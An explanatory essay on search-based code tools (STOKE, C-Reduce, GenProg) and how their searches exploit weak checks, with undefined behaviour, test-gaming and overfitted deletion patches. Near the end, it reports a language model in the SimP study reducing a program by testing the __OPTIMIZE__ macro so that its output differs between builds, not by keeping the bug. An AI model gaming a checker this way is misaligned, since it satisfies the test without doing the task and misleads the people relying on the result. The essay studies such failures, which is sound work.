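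STOKE starts from a function that LLVM has compiled to x86-64 without optimisation. Compilation has already turned most of the undefined operations in the C source, such as signed overflow, into ordinary instructions. STOKE counts the faults that remain at this level: bad memory accesses, floating-point exceptions, and reads from memory or registers with no defined contents.

### Random edits

The first superoptimiser, which Massalin described in 1987, tried every sequence of instructions in order of length. It reached sequences of 12 instructions, but only by using just 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, and x86-64 has nearly 400. STOKE instead keeps one current program, with room for 50 instructions and no loops, and proposes one random edit at a time. About half the edits change an operand, such as the register an instruction reads. The others change the operation, swap two instructions, or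 replace an instruction with a random one or an empty slot.

STOKE then compares the cost c of the proposed program R* with that of the current program R, and accepts the edit with probability

min(1, exp(−β · (c(R*) − c(R))))

where β is 0.1. It always accepts an edit that lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged. It accepts one that adds 10 to the cost 37% of the time, and one that adds 64 about once in 600 tries. The occasional bad step lets the search escape from a program that no single edit can improve.

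The search runs in two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed, in the hope of finding a different algorithm. The optimisation phase starts from a correct program and counts both correctness and speed. On a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, STOKE turned 116 lines of unoptimised code into 11 instructions that ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's best version and slightly faster than the library's handwritten assembly.

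### The cost function

STOKE runs each candidate on a set of tests, 32 by default, and compares the results with those of the original program T:

c(R) = Σ over tests (reg + mem + err) + perf

- **reg** is the number of bits that differ in the live registers, meaning those whose final values the surrounding program will use.
- **mem** is the same count for live memory.
- **err** is 1 × (segmentation faults) + 1 × (floating-point exceptions) + 2 × (undefined reads). A segmentation fault here is an access to an address that the test does not allow.
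- **perf** is the estimated running time of R minus that of T. The estimate adds up the average latency of each instruction, because timing every candidate would take too long.

(The paper prints the exponent in the acceptance rule as a ratio of costs, and perf with the subtraction reversed. Its own definitions imply the versions given here.)

Counting wrong bits guides the search by distinguishing a nearly correct program from a useless one, which a yes-or-no verdict would not do. Schkufza and colleagues also made STOKE add a penalty of 3 when the right value turns up in the wrong register, instead of counting every wrong bit in the right register. On the OpenSSL routine, the stricter count did little better than a purely random search in the time this relaxed count took to reach zero.

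### A rewrite that reads an empty register

Suppose the original function takes two 64-bit numbers and returns 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. In the notation below, the last operand is the destination:

```
cmpq   rsi, rdi    # compare the two inputs
sete   al          # al = 1 if equal, otherwise 0
movzbl al, eax     # put al in the result register
```

Two random 64-bit numbers are almost never equal, so the right answer is 0 on all 32 tests. If a random edit changes the last line to `movzbl cl, eax`, the program reads `cl` before anything has set it. On a real processor, `cl` would hold whatever earlier code had left there, but STOKE runs candidates in a sandbox that replaces undefined reads with zero. The edited program therefore returns 0 every time and has no wrong bits.

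The first two instructions no longer affect the result, so later edits can delete them. If each instruction has a latency of 1, the costs are as follows:

| Program | Wrong bits | Undefined reads × 2 | Running time against original | Cost without err | Cost with err |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last line reads `cl` | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Same, first two lines deleted | 0 | 64 | −2 | −2 | 62 |
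| Return the constant 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With the error term, the first edit incurs a penalty of 2 on each of the 32 tests, so STOKE accepts it about once in 600 proposals. If the term were removed, STOKE would always accept the edit and would then prefer the shortened program to the original.

The last row, "return 0", is a degenerate solution with no undefined behaviour. It passes every test and has the lowest cost in the table. Because it makes no undefined reads, changing the weight on them doesn't change its cost.

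### The sandbox and the solver

STOKE creates its tests by running the original program and recording which memory addresses it uses. On each test, a candidate may use only those addresses. The sandbox intercepts any other access, supplies zero and lets the candidate continue, so the fault increases the cost function without ending the run.

When a candidate has no wrong bits and no faults on any test, STOKE passes it to a solver, which compares it with the original on every starting state of the machine. If their live results differ from some starting state, that state becomes a new test, as in the counterexample-guided loop. Running the solver on every candidate would be far too slow, since it made well under 100 comparisons a second on the benchmarks, while the emulator ran almost 500,000 tests a second.

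In the example, the solver would reject "return 0" by finding any two equal inputs. It would also reject the program that reads `cl`, because the original never uses that register and the solver can therefore choose a starting value that gives the wrong answer. The final program's correctness thus comes from the solver's check, while the error term saves solver time by keeping the search away from candidates that would fail it. Some of those candidates could reach the solver repeatedly. If the counterexample depends on a nonzero `cl`, a sandbox that sets `cl` to zero again will let the candidate pass the new test too.

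The solver treats 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown functions that always give the same result for the same inputs, because reasoning about the real operations took too long. It can therefore reject a correct rewrite that replaces a multiplication with other operations.

Schkufza and colleagues leave equality unspecified where the original or the rewrite has undefined behaviour, because they hold that optimising an ill-formed program has no defined meaning. This resembles the freedom that refinement gives a compiler. The exemption also covers hardware exceptions, so a rewrite could drop a division whose only purpose was to stop the program when the divisor was zero. They note that preserving exceptions would be a straightforward extension.

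### Penalty or hard constraint

A large enough performance gain can outweigh any finite penalty. Once the solver has rejected "return 0" and added a test with equal inputs, that program has one wrong bit and a total cost of 1 − 2 = −1, which is still lower than the original's cost of 0. An undefined read on every test adds 64, but a rewrite as drastic as the one for OpenSSL removes about a hundred instructions and could save more than that. In either case, a tool that returned the lowest-cost program could return a wrong one.

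STOKE avoids this by applying a hard constraint at the end. Candidates that break the rules during the search are only penalised, but STOKE returns the best-scoring program among those whose correctness term is exactly zero. That term can be zero only if the candidate has no counted faults and the solver has found it equivalent.

The reason for allowing this is that the search may have to pass through a bad program to reach a good one. For instance, changing which register holds a value can take two edits, and after the first the program reads an empty register. *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (2021) gives the same reason for the design of K2, a descendant of STOKE. K2 optimises small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, whose checker rejects unsafe code. When K2 finds a candidate unsafe, it adds a very large constant to the candidate's cost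 function, which leaves only a small chance that the search accepts it. At the end, K2 loads its best programs into the kernel and discards any that the checker rejects. All of K2's final programs had passed this check when the paper appeared.

K2 also checks safety with a solver, so it can penalise a fault that no test has triggered. STOKE's error term counts only faults that occur on the tests, so a fault they miss adds no penalty, however heavily the term is weighted. Rejecting faulty candidates outright would not help either, because STOKE would not detect the fault.

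It is plausible that the finite penalty helps the search, but neither Schkufza and colleagues nor the K2 paper measures how much. Schkufza and colleagues report no run without the error term and no run that rejects faulty candidates immediately. The K2 paper supports its choice by citing an illustration in their paper.

Wrong programs can also stall the search when the final check works perfectly. One benchmark rounds a number up to the next power of two. The answer has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test, or 32 bits in all. That program contains no part of a correct solution, so the search cannot gradually improve it into one. STOKE's synthesis phase failed on this benchmark and two others with similar traps. The optimisation phase still produced good code for all three because it starts from the original program.

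### When only the tests decide

The solver in the 2013 version cannot handle loops, and floating-point code is difficult for solvers in general. *Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision* (2014) extends STOKE to numerical code by letting the user choose how far a result may differ from the original program's. Some rewrites of Intel's numeric library ran up to six times as fast. Most of these rewrites could not be formally proved correct, so the method searches for the input that gives the largest error, with no guarantee of finding it.

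Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology show errors that STOKE can miss. Schaap (2022), in *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, ran the tool five times on a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. All five rewrites were wrong at zero, with one returning −1 and four returning 1. A test that picks all 64 bits of a floating-point number at random has a 1 in 2^63 chance of picking zero, so random tests would essentially never reveal the error. The rewrites were also not measurably faster than the original.

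Schaap's second function adds up evenly spaced numbers in a loop. STOKE found a rewrite in only one of the runs, and that rewrite could loop forever. In the printed assembly code, the loop ends only when a certain register holds 1, but the first pass sets that register to the number of steps requested, so the loop never ends if that number is two or more. This is a simpler explanation than Schaap's, which is floating-point rounding.

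Schaap also suspects that STOKE's test generator treats a program as stuck if it loops for too long, and so produces no tests with long loops. A random 32-bit step count is usually either enormous or negative, and the function skips the loop when the count is negative. Without the enormous counts, hardly any test would run the loop, which would explain how the rewrite passed.

The companion thesis, *Evaluating STOKE* (Kowalewski, 2022), reports that a rewritten part of a travelling-salesman program passed every generated test and then crashed with a segmentation fault in actual use. It also describes a solution for the function p21, which takes a number x and cycles through three values, so that a becomes b, b becomes c, and c becomes a. The thesis reports a 51% speed-up and calls the solution really efficient, but the four instructions in the printed code only return c.

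That is correct when x is b. But if a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3, an input of 1 should give 2 and an input of 3 should give 1, and the rewrite returns 3 for both. If the tests chose all four numbers at random, the chance that x would equal a or c in at least one of 32 tests is about 1 in 67 million. The five-instruction rewrite that Schkufza and colleagues published for the same function in 2013 handles all three cases.

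Both students tested a handful of small programs, several with loops, which STOKE was not originally built to handle. Schaap warns against generalising to the whole tool, and the theses can't be used to estimate how often STOKE's rewrites are wrong. But the failures the students found don't require unusual inputs. Zero is an obvious test for a function that returns a number's sign, and any programmer checking p21 by hand would try a, b and c.

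### Stating the condition

A rewrite that fails on some inputs can still be useful if those inputs never occur. For example, "return c" is a valid replacement for p21 in a program that never calls it with x equal to a or c. *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that looks for rewrites that are equivalent to the original only under a precondition on the inputs, and tries to prove that equivalence, including for code with loops. The rewritten code was often several times as fast as code from production compilers, which usually lack the information about a program's inputs needed to make such changes.

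Real inputs must satisfy the precondition, or the equivalence is vacuous. Sharma and colleagues describe finding "non-trivial and useful conditions" as one of the two main difficulties, along with the proof itself, and they address both by combining tests with two kinds of formal analysis. For p21, the tests may have hidden the assumption that x differs from a and c. If that assumption is written as a precondition, a programmer can check it against the places where the function is called.

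## C-Reduce: shrinking test programs until they become invalid

While STOKE looks for a faster program that gives the same results as the original, a test-case reducer looks for a shorter program that still makes a compiler fail. Compiler developers need reducers because the programs that expose bugs tend to be long. Csmith, a generator of random C programs, has exposed more than 400 previously unknown compiler bugs, and it worked best when its programs averaged 81 kilobytes. Inputs of that size make debugging a compiler difficult, so the GCC and LLVM projects ask people to shorten the program before they report a bug.

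*Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes C-Reduce, which automates this work. It applies more than 50 kinds of edit, such as deleting lines, changing a constant to 0 or 1, or removing a parameter from a function and from every call to it. After each edit, it runs a user-written script called the interestingness test. If the script accepts the edited program (the variant), C-Reduce continues from there. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries another edit. It stops when no edit produces a variant that the script accepts.

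### What the script has to check

The hardest bugs to reduce are wrong-code bugs, or miscompilations, in which the compiler produces a program that runs but does the wrong thing. For a random program nobody knows the right output in advance, so the script usually compares the suspect compiler B with a reference compiler A. The search problem is then:

minimise |p| subject to Valid(p) and out_A(p) ≠ out_B(p)

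Here |p| is the length of the program p, and out_A(p) is p's output when compiled with compiler A. Valid(p) means that p has no undefined behaviour and doesn't depend on unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. If p isn't valid, different outputs don't prove that either compiler has a bug, because C may allow both.

The second condition is easy to check by compiling p twice and comparing the results. The first is much harder, because a compiler can't in general determine whether a program will read through a null pointer or access an array past its end. The compiler under test therefore gives no reliable warning that its input has become invalid.

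A script can also have simpler loopholes. According to *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)*, several users have compared the tool to the sorcerer's apprentice, and it is easy to accidentally write a script that accepts an empty file. Tratt reports in *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* that a newer reducer, Shrink Ray, tries the empty input to catch this mistake, and that the check catches him "worryingly often".

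### Deleting one line

Regehr and colleagues illustrate the validity problem with a very small program:

```
int main (void) {
  int x;
  x = 2;
  return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose compiler A correctly produces a program that returns 3, while compiler B has a bug and its program returns something else. The reducer tries deleting the third line:

```
int main (void) {
  int x;
  return x + 1;
}
```

The new program reads x before anything has set it. Any result is now acceptable, so A and B may disagree even if neither has a bug. On a common Linux platform, GCC and Clang gave different results for this program, even with optimisation turned off. A script that only compares outputs accepts this shorter variant.

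In a longer program, this one deletion can lead the search away from the compiler bug. At first the outputs may differ for two reasons, the compiler bug and the uninitialised read. The reducer can now delete the code that triggers the bug, because the uninitialised read is enough to keep the outputs different. From then on, each variant has to preserve only the read. The search is greedy, so it continues only from the last variant it accepted. To get back to the compiler bug, it would have to restore the deleted code, and its edits are not designed for that.

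A stricter script could reject any program for which either compiler warns about an uninitialised variable. Regehr and colleagues think this would probably work here. But such warnings are unreliable once function calls, arrays or pointers are involved, and uninitialised reads are only one of C's many kinds of undefined behaviour.

Tratt suggests another easy improvement, which is to require a particular output from the reference build instead of accepting any difference. If A's program must return 3, the variant above fails unless the leftover value of x happens to be 2. However, the reducer can then no longer make harmless changes that alter the right answer, such as replacing the 2 with a 0. The rule also does not exclude undefined behaviour in general. For example, when x is INT_MAX, `x + 1 > x` typically gives 0 in an unoptimised build and 1 in an optimised one. A script that expects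 0 from the first build and something else from the second would accept this as a compiler bug.

### How often reduction goes wrong

Compiler developers lose patience with invalid bug reports. The makers of the Keil C compiler state on their website that fewer than 1% of the bug reports they get describe actual bugs. In Regehr and colleagues' experience, compiler teams will at best ignore a report whose test program depends on an uninitialised variable.

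To measure the problem, C-Reduce's developers collected 98 Csmith programs that triggered bugs in five families of compilers. Of these, 57 crashed a compiler and 41 made one produce wrong code. They reduced those 41 with C-Reduce and with Berkeley delta, an older tool that only deletes lines. Every run produced variants with undefined behaviour that got past compiler warnings, Clang's static analyser and Valgrind, which looks for memory errors while a program runs. Stronger checkers caught these variants.

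Regehr and colleagues then repeated the wrong-code reductions using only the weaker checks. Of the 41 final programs, 12 (29%) executed undefined behaviour that made them unfit for a bug report. The researchers add that a compiler team would start to ignore someone after fewer than 12 such reports.

Even with three kinds of check running, the search ended on an invalid variant in 29% of cases. That figure comes from a fairly small set of random programs, so the rate for ordinary software could be quite different.

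### Generating valid programs or filtering out invalid ones

A reducer can avoid invalid programs by never generating them. Regehr and colleagues didn't know how to do this for C in general, but Csmith generates valid programs, so they built two reducers on top of it.

The simpler one, Seq-Reduce, works on the sequence of integers that determines everything Csmith generates, instead of on the program text. It changes some of the integers at random, has Csmith generate a new program from them, and keeps the program if it is shorter and still triggers the bug. The result is valid because Csmith generated it. However, a change near the start of the sequence affects all of Csmith's later choices, so code needed to trigger the bug tends to disappear if it comes late in the program. The second tool, Fast-Reduce, runs the Csmith program to record which code executes and what each function call does,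 then removes unused code and replaces calls with their recorded effects.

The alternative is to generate variants without ensuring that they are valid, then filter out the invalid ones with a tool that checks programs against the rules of C. Regehr and colleagues used two such tools, KCC and Frama-C. KCC is an interpreter derived from a formal definition of C. It stops when a program does something undefined, because the definition has no next step. Frama-C is a static analyser, which normally has to approximate because it covers all possible inputs at once. Csmith programs take no input, so Frama-C can follow their single execution exactly, like an interpreter.

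These checkers are slow, so the script runs the cheap checks first. It rejects variants that don't compile or that produce certain warnings, can then try Valgrind and Clang's analyser, and passes only the survivors to KCC or Frama-C. The results for the 41 wrong-code programs, which averaged 58,208 bytes before reduction, were:

| Reducer | Source of validity | Mean size (bytes) | Median size (bytes) | Median time (minutes) |
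|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Reduce | Csmith | 14,462 | 11,097 | 20 |
| Fast-Reduce | Csmith | 15,470 | 2,990 | under 1 |
| Berkeley delta | Frama-C | 7,256 | 6,559 | 4 |
| C-Reduce | Frama-C | 258 | 192 | 7 |
| C-Reduce | KCC | 259 | 199 | 72 |

(The 20 minutes for Seq-Reduce is a time limit, and the figures are for the best of four runs in parallel.)

C-Reduce was the only tool whose results Regehr and colleagues would consistently have pasted straight into a bug report. Its advantage comes from its larger set of edits, many of which can break a program. Berkeley delta used the same filter, but its results were still 28 times as long on average. The filter lets C-Reduce try such edits without having to prove each one safe, and it works for programs that Csmith didn't generate.

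The choice of checker had almost no effect on the size of the reduced programs but a large effect on how long reduction took. KCC and Frama-C sometimes disagreed about whether a variant was valid, often because one of them had run out of time. Some disagreements arose because the C standard isn't entirely clear on questions such as whether `(s.f1=0) + (s.f2=0)` is defined when the two fields may share a byte, and asking experts did not always settle them.

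Frama-C's designers decided that, in doubtful cases, the tool should warn about a construct if a compiler developer would cite its undefinedness as a reason not to fix a bug. This rule is arguably a better specification than the letter of the standard, because the reduced program is meant to get a bug fixed.

The checker can also be wrong. In *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, Cuoq, Monate and colleagues ran Csmith's output through Frama-C and found and fixed fifty bugs in Frama-C and several in Csmith. Both remedies depend on Frama-C or Csmith, so this testing was useful groundwork.

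### A miscompilation in GMP

Csmith programs suit these checkers unusually well. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* describes Regehr's later attempt to use the same process on real software. He chose GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and a version of LLVM about five years old that compiled it wrongly. One failing unit test needed 128 C files. To check for undefined behaviour, he used tis-interpreter, which runs C programs with very thorough checks.

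Each run of the script took almost 40 seconds, and the first reduction took a few days. It emptied 119 of the 128 files and left about 5 KB of code in the others, but when Regehr merged these into a single file, the bug no longer appeared. He started again by merging the files first, and C-Reduce cut the resulting 800 KB of code to just under 4 KB.

He then left out the check for undefined behaviour. The result was only 1 KB long, and it misbehaved because it wrote outside the bounds of an array. The invalid program was the better answer if judged only by length. In Regehr's experience, a program that triggers a miscompilation is "roughly 100% likely" to become invalid when it is reduced without regard to undefined behaviour. This figure is an estimate rather than a count, but it is consistent with the 29% that remained when weaker checks were running.

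Regehr also tried replacing tis-interpreter with two common sanitizers, UBSan and AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory accesses. He had little luck getting a valid program over a few reductions. The variants kept acquiring other faults, including uninitialised storage and calls through function pointers of the wrong type.

Sanitizers report only what happens during a particular run, but this usual weakness matters less here because the script runs the program it is judging. However, the two sanitizers don't cover every kind of undefined behaviour, and the search moved to the kinds they missed. A third, MemorySanitizer, looks for uninitialised reads and might have closed one of these gaps. Regehr thought some combination of compilers and flags would most likely have worked for this reduction, but he gave up before finding it. In general, he thinks even all three sanitizers together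 are not a completely reliable detector.

GMP's developers say compilers now cause most problems with the library. Regehr guesses that some of the apparent miscompilations came from undefined integer operations that GMP used to contain. If so, the original programs were already invalid, which is why he recommends running unit tests through a checker before blaming the compiler.

### Why crash bugs need less checking

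*Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* shows a typical C-Reduce result from LLVM's bug database, a short function whose endless loop writes to successive elements of a one-element array. If the function were called, the second pass through the loop would write out of bounds. The report was still useful because LLVM crashed while compiling the code. The C standard allows a compiler to translate an undefined program into nonsense, but developers generally don't accept a compiler that crashes on one. Regehr and colleagues describe this as a matter of quality of implementation, and they skipped the slow validity checks for their 57 crash bugs. C-Reduce finished each of these in under 20 minutes, and the results averaged 151 bytes. Part of the gain came from no longer needing a complete program with a main function.

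A crash is also easier to identify than a wrong-code bug. The compiler usually prints an error message that names the failed assertion or its place in the compiler's source code, and the script can check for that exact message. A wrong-code bug produces no such message, so even a valid reduced program may expose a different bug from the original one. Regehr and colleagues advise fixing whatever bug the reduced program triggers, then checking whether the original program still fails.

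### Reducers that use language models

Recent reducers let a language model propose the edits. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) present one in *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models*. It reduced 30 C programs to an average of 82 tokens (words and symbols of code), compared with 135 for C-Reduce. They believe it is the first tool to beat C-Reduce on C. The model can, for instance, work out that a variable is never zero and simplify every expression that tests it.

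Their system uses a conventional program to run the user's checker on every candidate, as C-Reduce does, and accepts the model's edits only if they pass. This protects the result from the model's faulty reasoning only when the checker can detect the error. A reducer that finds shorter programs may also find shorter invalid ones that the checker accepts.

In *SimP*, Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a new kind of shortcut. They gave a language model a large program that behaved differently with and without optimisation, and simply asked it to reduce the program while preserving the bug. Some of its attempts used `__OPTIMIZE__`, a macro that GCC defines only when optimisation is on. A program that tests this macro can be written to print something different in each case. Xiong and colleagues concluded from the model's reasoning that it was looking for a program that behaves differently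 under different settings, rather than one that preserves the cause of the bug.

A program of this kind may contain no undefined behaviour, so KCC or Frama-C might find nothing wrong with it. Xiong and colleagues say that these attempts failed validation. But the filter they describe for a later stage of their tool keeps any candidate whose results still differ between compiler settings, so a working version of the macro trick would pass. Their prompt tells the model to avoid new undefined behaviour, which is a weaker safeguard than checking for it. Their evaluation covers 23 wrong-code bugs and measures time, size and cost, so it gives no figure comparable to the 29% from 2012.

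Language models also write test programs, but they lack Csmith's built-in rules for avoiding undefined behaviour. *ReFuzzer* (2025) addresses the false alarms that result when a fault in such a program, such as division by zero, looks like a miscompilation. Programs that don't compile are less dangerous. *DRReduce* (2026) deals with reducers that delete a declaration but leave code that depends on it. The checker rejects these variants, so they lead to missed reductions rather than false bug reports.

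An invalid test case can also mislead the program meant to fix the bug. In *claude c compiler* (2026), Regehr tests a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude. To shorten the programs it miscompiled, he used C-Vise, a rewrite of C-Reduce that most engineers now use, according to the textbook chapter *C-Reduce and Compiler Test-Case Reduction*. He then gave each short program to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and asked it to repair the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 random programs from each of two generators exposed no further miscompilations. Codex went badly wrong once, when a poorly reduced program contained undefined behaviour and there was no real bug to fix. Regehr noticed and discarded Codex's work.

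## GenProg: program repairs that delete what the tests do not check

In Regehr's experiment, Codex had to change a faulty program until it passed its tests, a task known as automated program repair. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, introduced GenProg in 2009 as one of the first tools to do this for real C programs. GenProg takes a faulty program and a test suite, and needs no formal specification. At least one test must fail because of the bug, and the tests that already pass represent the behaviour to keep.

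Repair researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes every test, whether or not it fixes the bug, and "overfitted" if it is plausible but wrong. Because the tests are the whole specification here, an overfitted patch is a degenerate solution. Most of GenProg's plausible patches were overfitted, and nearly all of them removed code.

### How GenProg searches

GenProg uses genetic programming, an imitation of natural selection. In the version that Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, described in 2012, each member of the population is a patch, stored as a list of edits. The search repeats four steps:

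1. **Choose a statement to edit.** A statement that only failing tests execute has weight 1. One that both passing and failing tests execute has weight 0.1, and one that no test executes has weight 0.
2. **Edit it.** With equal probability, GenProg deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement before it, or replaces it with such a copy. The copies come from elsewhere in the same program. Earlier versions could also swap two statements, but swaps were up to ten times less successful.
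3. **Score the patch.** The score is a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes, in which the originally failing tests count double. To save time, GenProg runs only a sample of the other tests at first, and it runs the full suite on the patches with the highest scores.
4. **Breed the better patches.** GenProg joins the edit lists of two patches, drops each edit with a probability of one half, and mutates the result.

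The search ends when a patch passes the full suite or time runs out.

These rules make deletions easy to find. Suppose only the failing test reaches a certain statement, which therefore has weight 1. In the 2012 experiments, the weights in a program added up to 110 on average. With that total, a random edit has a 1 in 330 chance of deleting the statement (1/110 × 1/3). Inserting a particular line before it is much less likely, because GenProg also has to pick the right line to copy. With 1,000 candidate lines, the chance is 1 in 330,000. If the correct repair needs an expression that appears nowhere in the program, GenProg can't produce that repair.

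### The empty list and the deleted file

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search, includes two about program repair. In the first, a real case of the empty-list sort, MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

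In the second, the tests compared a program's output with the right answer stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks when they were missing, so every other candidate in the population then got full marks too.

The collection retells these anecdotes from earlier work and doesn't print the patches or report how many runs ended this way. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a keynote by Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, also includes both, with a few lines on each in the slides, so the events probably happened roughly as told.

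Weimer's slides add several more examples. An early experiment used a small web server with five tests and a bug that let an attacker take control through POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. GenProg removed support for POST. Other candidates slept forever, which satisfied a limit on processor time, or sent the developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam. Weimer advised asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test.

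According to Weimer, a sixth test was enough to get a good repair for the web server, and more tests also improved the sorting repair. These results suggest that writing better tests would be enough to fix the problem, though later experiments on larger programs were less encouraging.

### From 55 repaired bugs to two

The 2012 study was by far the largest of its kind. Le Goues and colleagues searched the histories of eight open-source programs for versions where a developer's change made a failing test pass. They found 105 bugs in 5.1 million lines of code, with 10,193 tests. They reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the 105, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time.

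The patches and the testing code were public, so others could check them. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues applied each patch, reran the tests, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 passed the tests they had supposedly passed already, and five were correct. Qi and colleagues did the same for two related tools, RSRepair, which replaces the genetic search with a random one, and AE, which tries patches in a fixed order.

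| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

(For RSRepair, the figures cover only the first five patches for each bug. A "deletion" here includes inserting a single return or exit statement, which skips the code after it.)

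The drop from 55 bugs to 18 came from faults in the testing code. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, the signal for success, and ignored the image it produced. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. Any patch that makes the program exit with code 0 can pass such a check. Of 155 libtiff patches, 137 gave wrong output on the tests.

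The harness for the PHP language also had a fault, but a different one. PHP's test script is itself a PHP program, and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script that was testing it. The harness checked only the upper eight bits of the status that the operating system returned, which hold the exit code. A crash is recorded in the lower eight bits, so a patch that crashed the test script counted as a success. Only 29 of the PHP patches, covering five of the 28 PHP bugs reported as fixed, really passed. Weimer had described the same fault in the 2013 talk, including a GenProg "fix" that crashed every time.

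### What the deletions removed

The drop from 18 bugs to two has a different cause, because these patches did pass the tests. In a common pattern, a program has a feature that only one test exercises, and that test fails because of the bug. If a patch removes the feature, the failure disappears and the other tests still pass.

Some of GenProg's patches had serious effects. One version of libtiff contained a faulty check for integer overflow that sometimes rejected valid input. The generated patches removed the check, which also protected against a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for gzip left it unable to decompress non-zero files. Other patches removed the code that frees memory, which avoided a memory error but caused a memory leak.

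Several patches relied on undefined behaviour. They deleted the code that initialises a variable, and the program still passed the tests using whatever value happened to be in memory. Qi and colleagues note that such a patch can fail when the program runs in a different environment.

To find out how much of this was due to the tests, Qi and colleagues fixed the testing code, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of these two bugs and ran it once more, GenProg found no patches.

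This qualifies Weimer's advice. Better tests eliminated the degenerate patches, but GenProg did not find correct ones to replace them. One likely reason is that the correct repairs were not in the search space. Another is that for most of the bugs, the original program failed only one test. The score then gives almost no guidance, and the genetic search becomes a random search.

### Kali, a tool that only deletes

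Since the patches were nearly all deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality. It forces an if-statement to go one way, inserts an early return, or removes a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 most suspicious statements, so it has at most 1,700 patches to test per bug, while the other tools appear to have tens of thousands.

On the same 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for three, at least as many of each as any of the other three tools. GenProg's copying, breeding and scoring therefore added nothing measurable on this benchmark. Kali is best understood as a baseline, because if a repair tool doesn't clearly beat it, the tool's success rate mostly measures how much of the program the tests leave unchecked.

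Deletion is sometimes the right repair. For two of the bugs that Kali fixed correctly, the developers also simply deleted an if-statement. Even the wrong patches often changed the same line or function as the developer's repair, so they could help a programmer find the bug. Qi and colleagues recommend them only for that purpose.

Long and Rinard, two of the four authors, also built competing repair tools, and judging whether a patch is correct can involve opinion. It mostly didn't here, because the researchers supplied a failing test for every patch they called wrong. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to a program's behaviour rather than faults. The main uncertainty is how well the result applies to programs with more thorough tests, where Qi and colleagues would expect deletion to succeed less often.

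### Tests that the search never saw

A held-out test is one that the search doesn't use, so it can show whether a patch works beyond the tests that selected it. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Le Goues, used held-out tests to evaluate repairs to 998 faulty programs from a beginners' programming course. Each of the six assignments had two independent suites of six to ten tests. The course instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and the researchers generated the other from a model solution. They repaired each program with one suite and judged the result with the other.

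GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) were unlikely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed. RSRepair did the most harm to programs that were nearly right, often leaving them worse than before. GenProg overfitted less on those programs but did not improve them much. Test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches, as did using the instructor's tests instead of generated tests.

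The beginner students who had repaired the same programs also overfitted, and the tools' patches did no worse than theirs on held-out tests. This comparison is more favourable to GenProg than the 2015 re-examination, but beginners are a weak baseline, and the model solutions were at most 24 lines long. We can't learn from programs this small what happens when a patch removes a feature from a large one.

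### How GenProg's authors replied

GenProg's developers did not dispute the faults in the testing code. Qi and colleagues thank Weimer for comments on their drafts and say that the benchmark's developers were working on corrections. But people kept citing the figure of 55. In a letter to Communications of the ACM responding to a December 2019 article, Rinard complained that the results were still missing from the GenProg websites, although his group had sent them to the authors in 2014.

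Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*. They regard GenProg mainly as proof that a tool could generate useful patches for real programs at all. They accept that tests are always a partial specification, and they don't revisit the count of 55. They mainly argue about what should count as a good repair.

They think that comparing each patch with the developer's own is probably too strict. In one example, a loop in the directory server OpenLDAP let attackers disable the server by sending very large request tags. GenProg deleted the loop, and the deletion limited tags to values up to 127. The developers' repair kept the larger range, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two patches behave the same in practice.

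They also argue that a deletion can be acceptable in an emergency. In their 2012 case study, a web server ran a version of PHP with a vulnerability in its text-replacement function. GenProg removed the vulnerability but also disabled single-character replacements. The researchers replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. Many operators would accept losing that feature if an attack were under way and no programmer were available.

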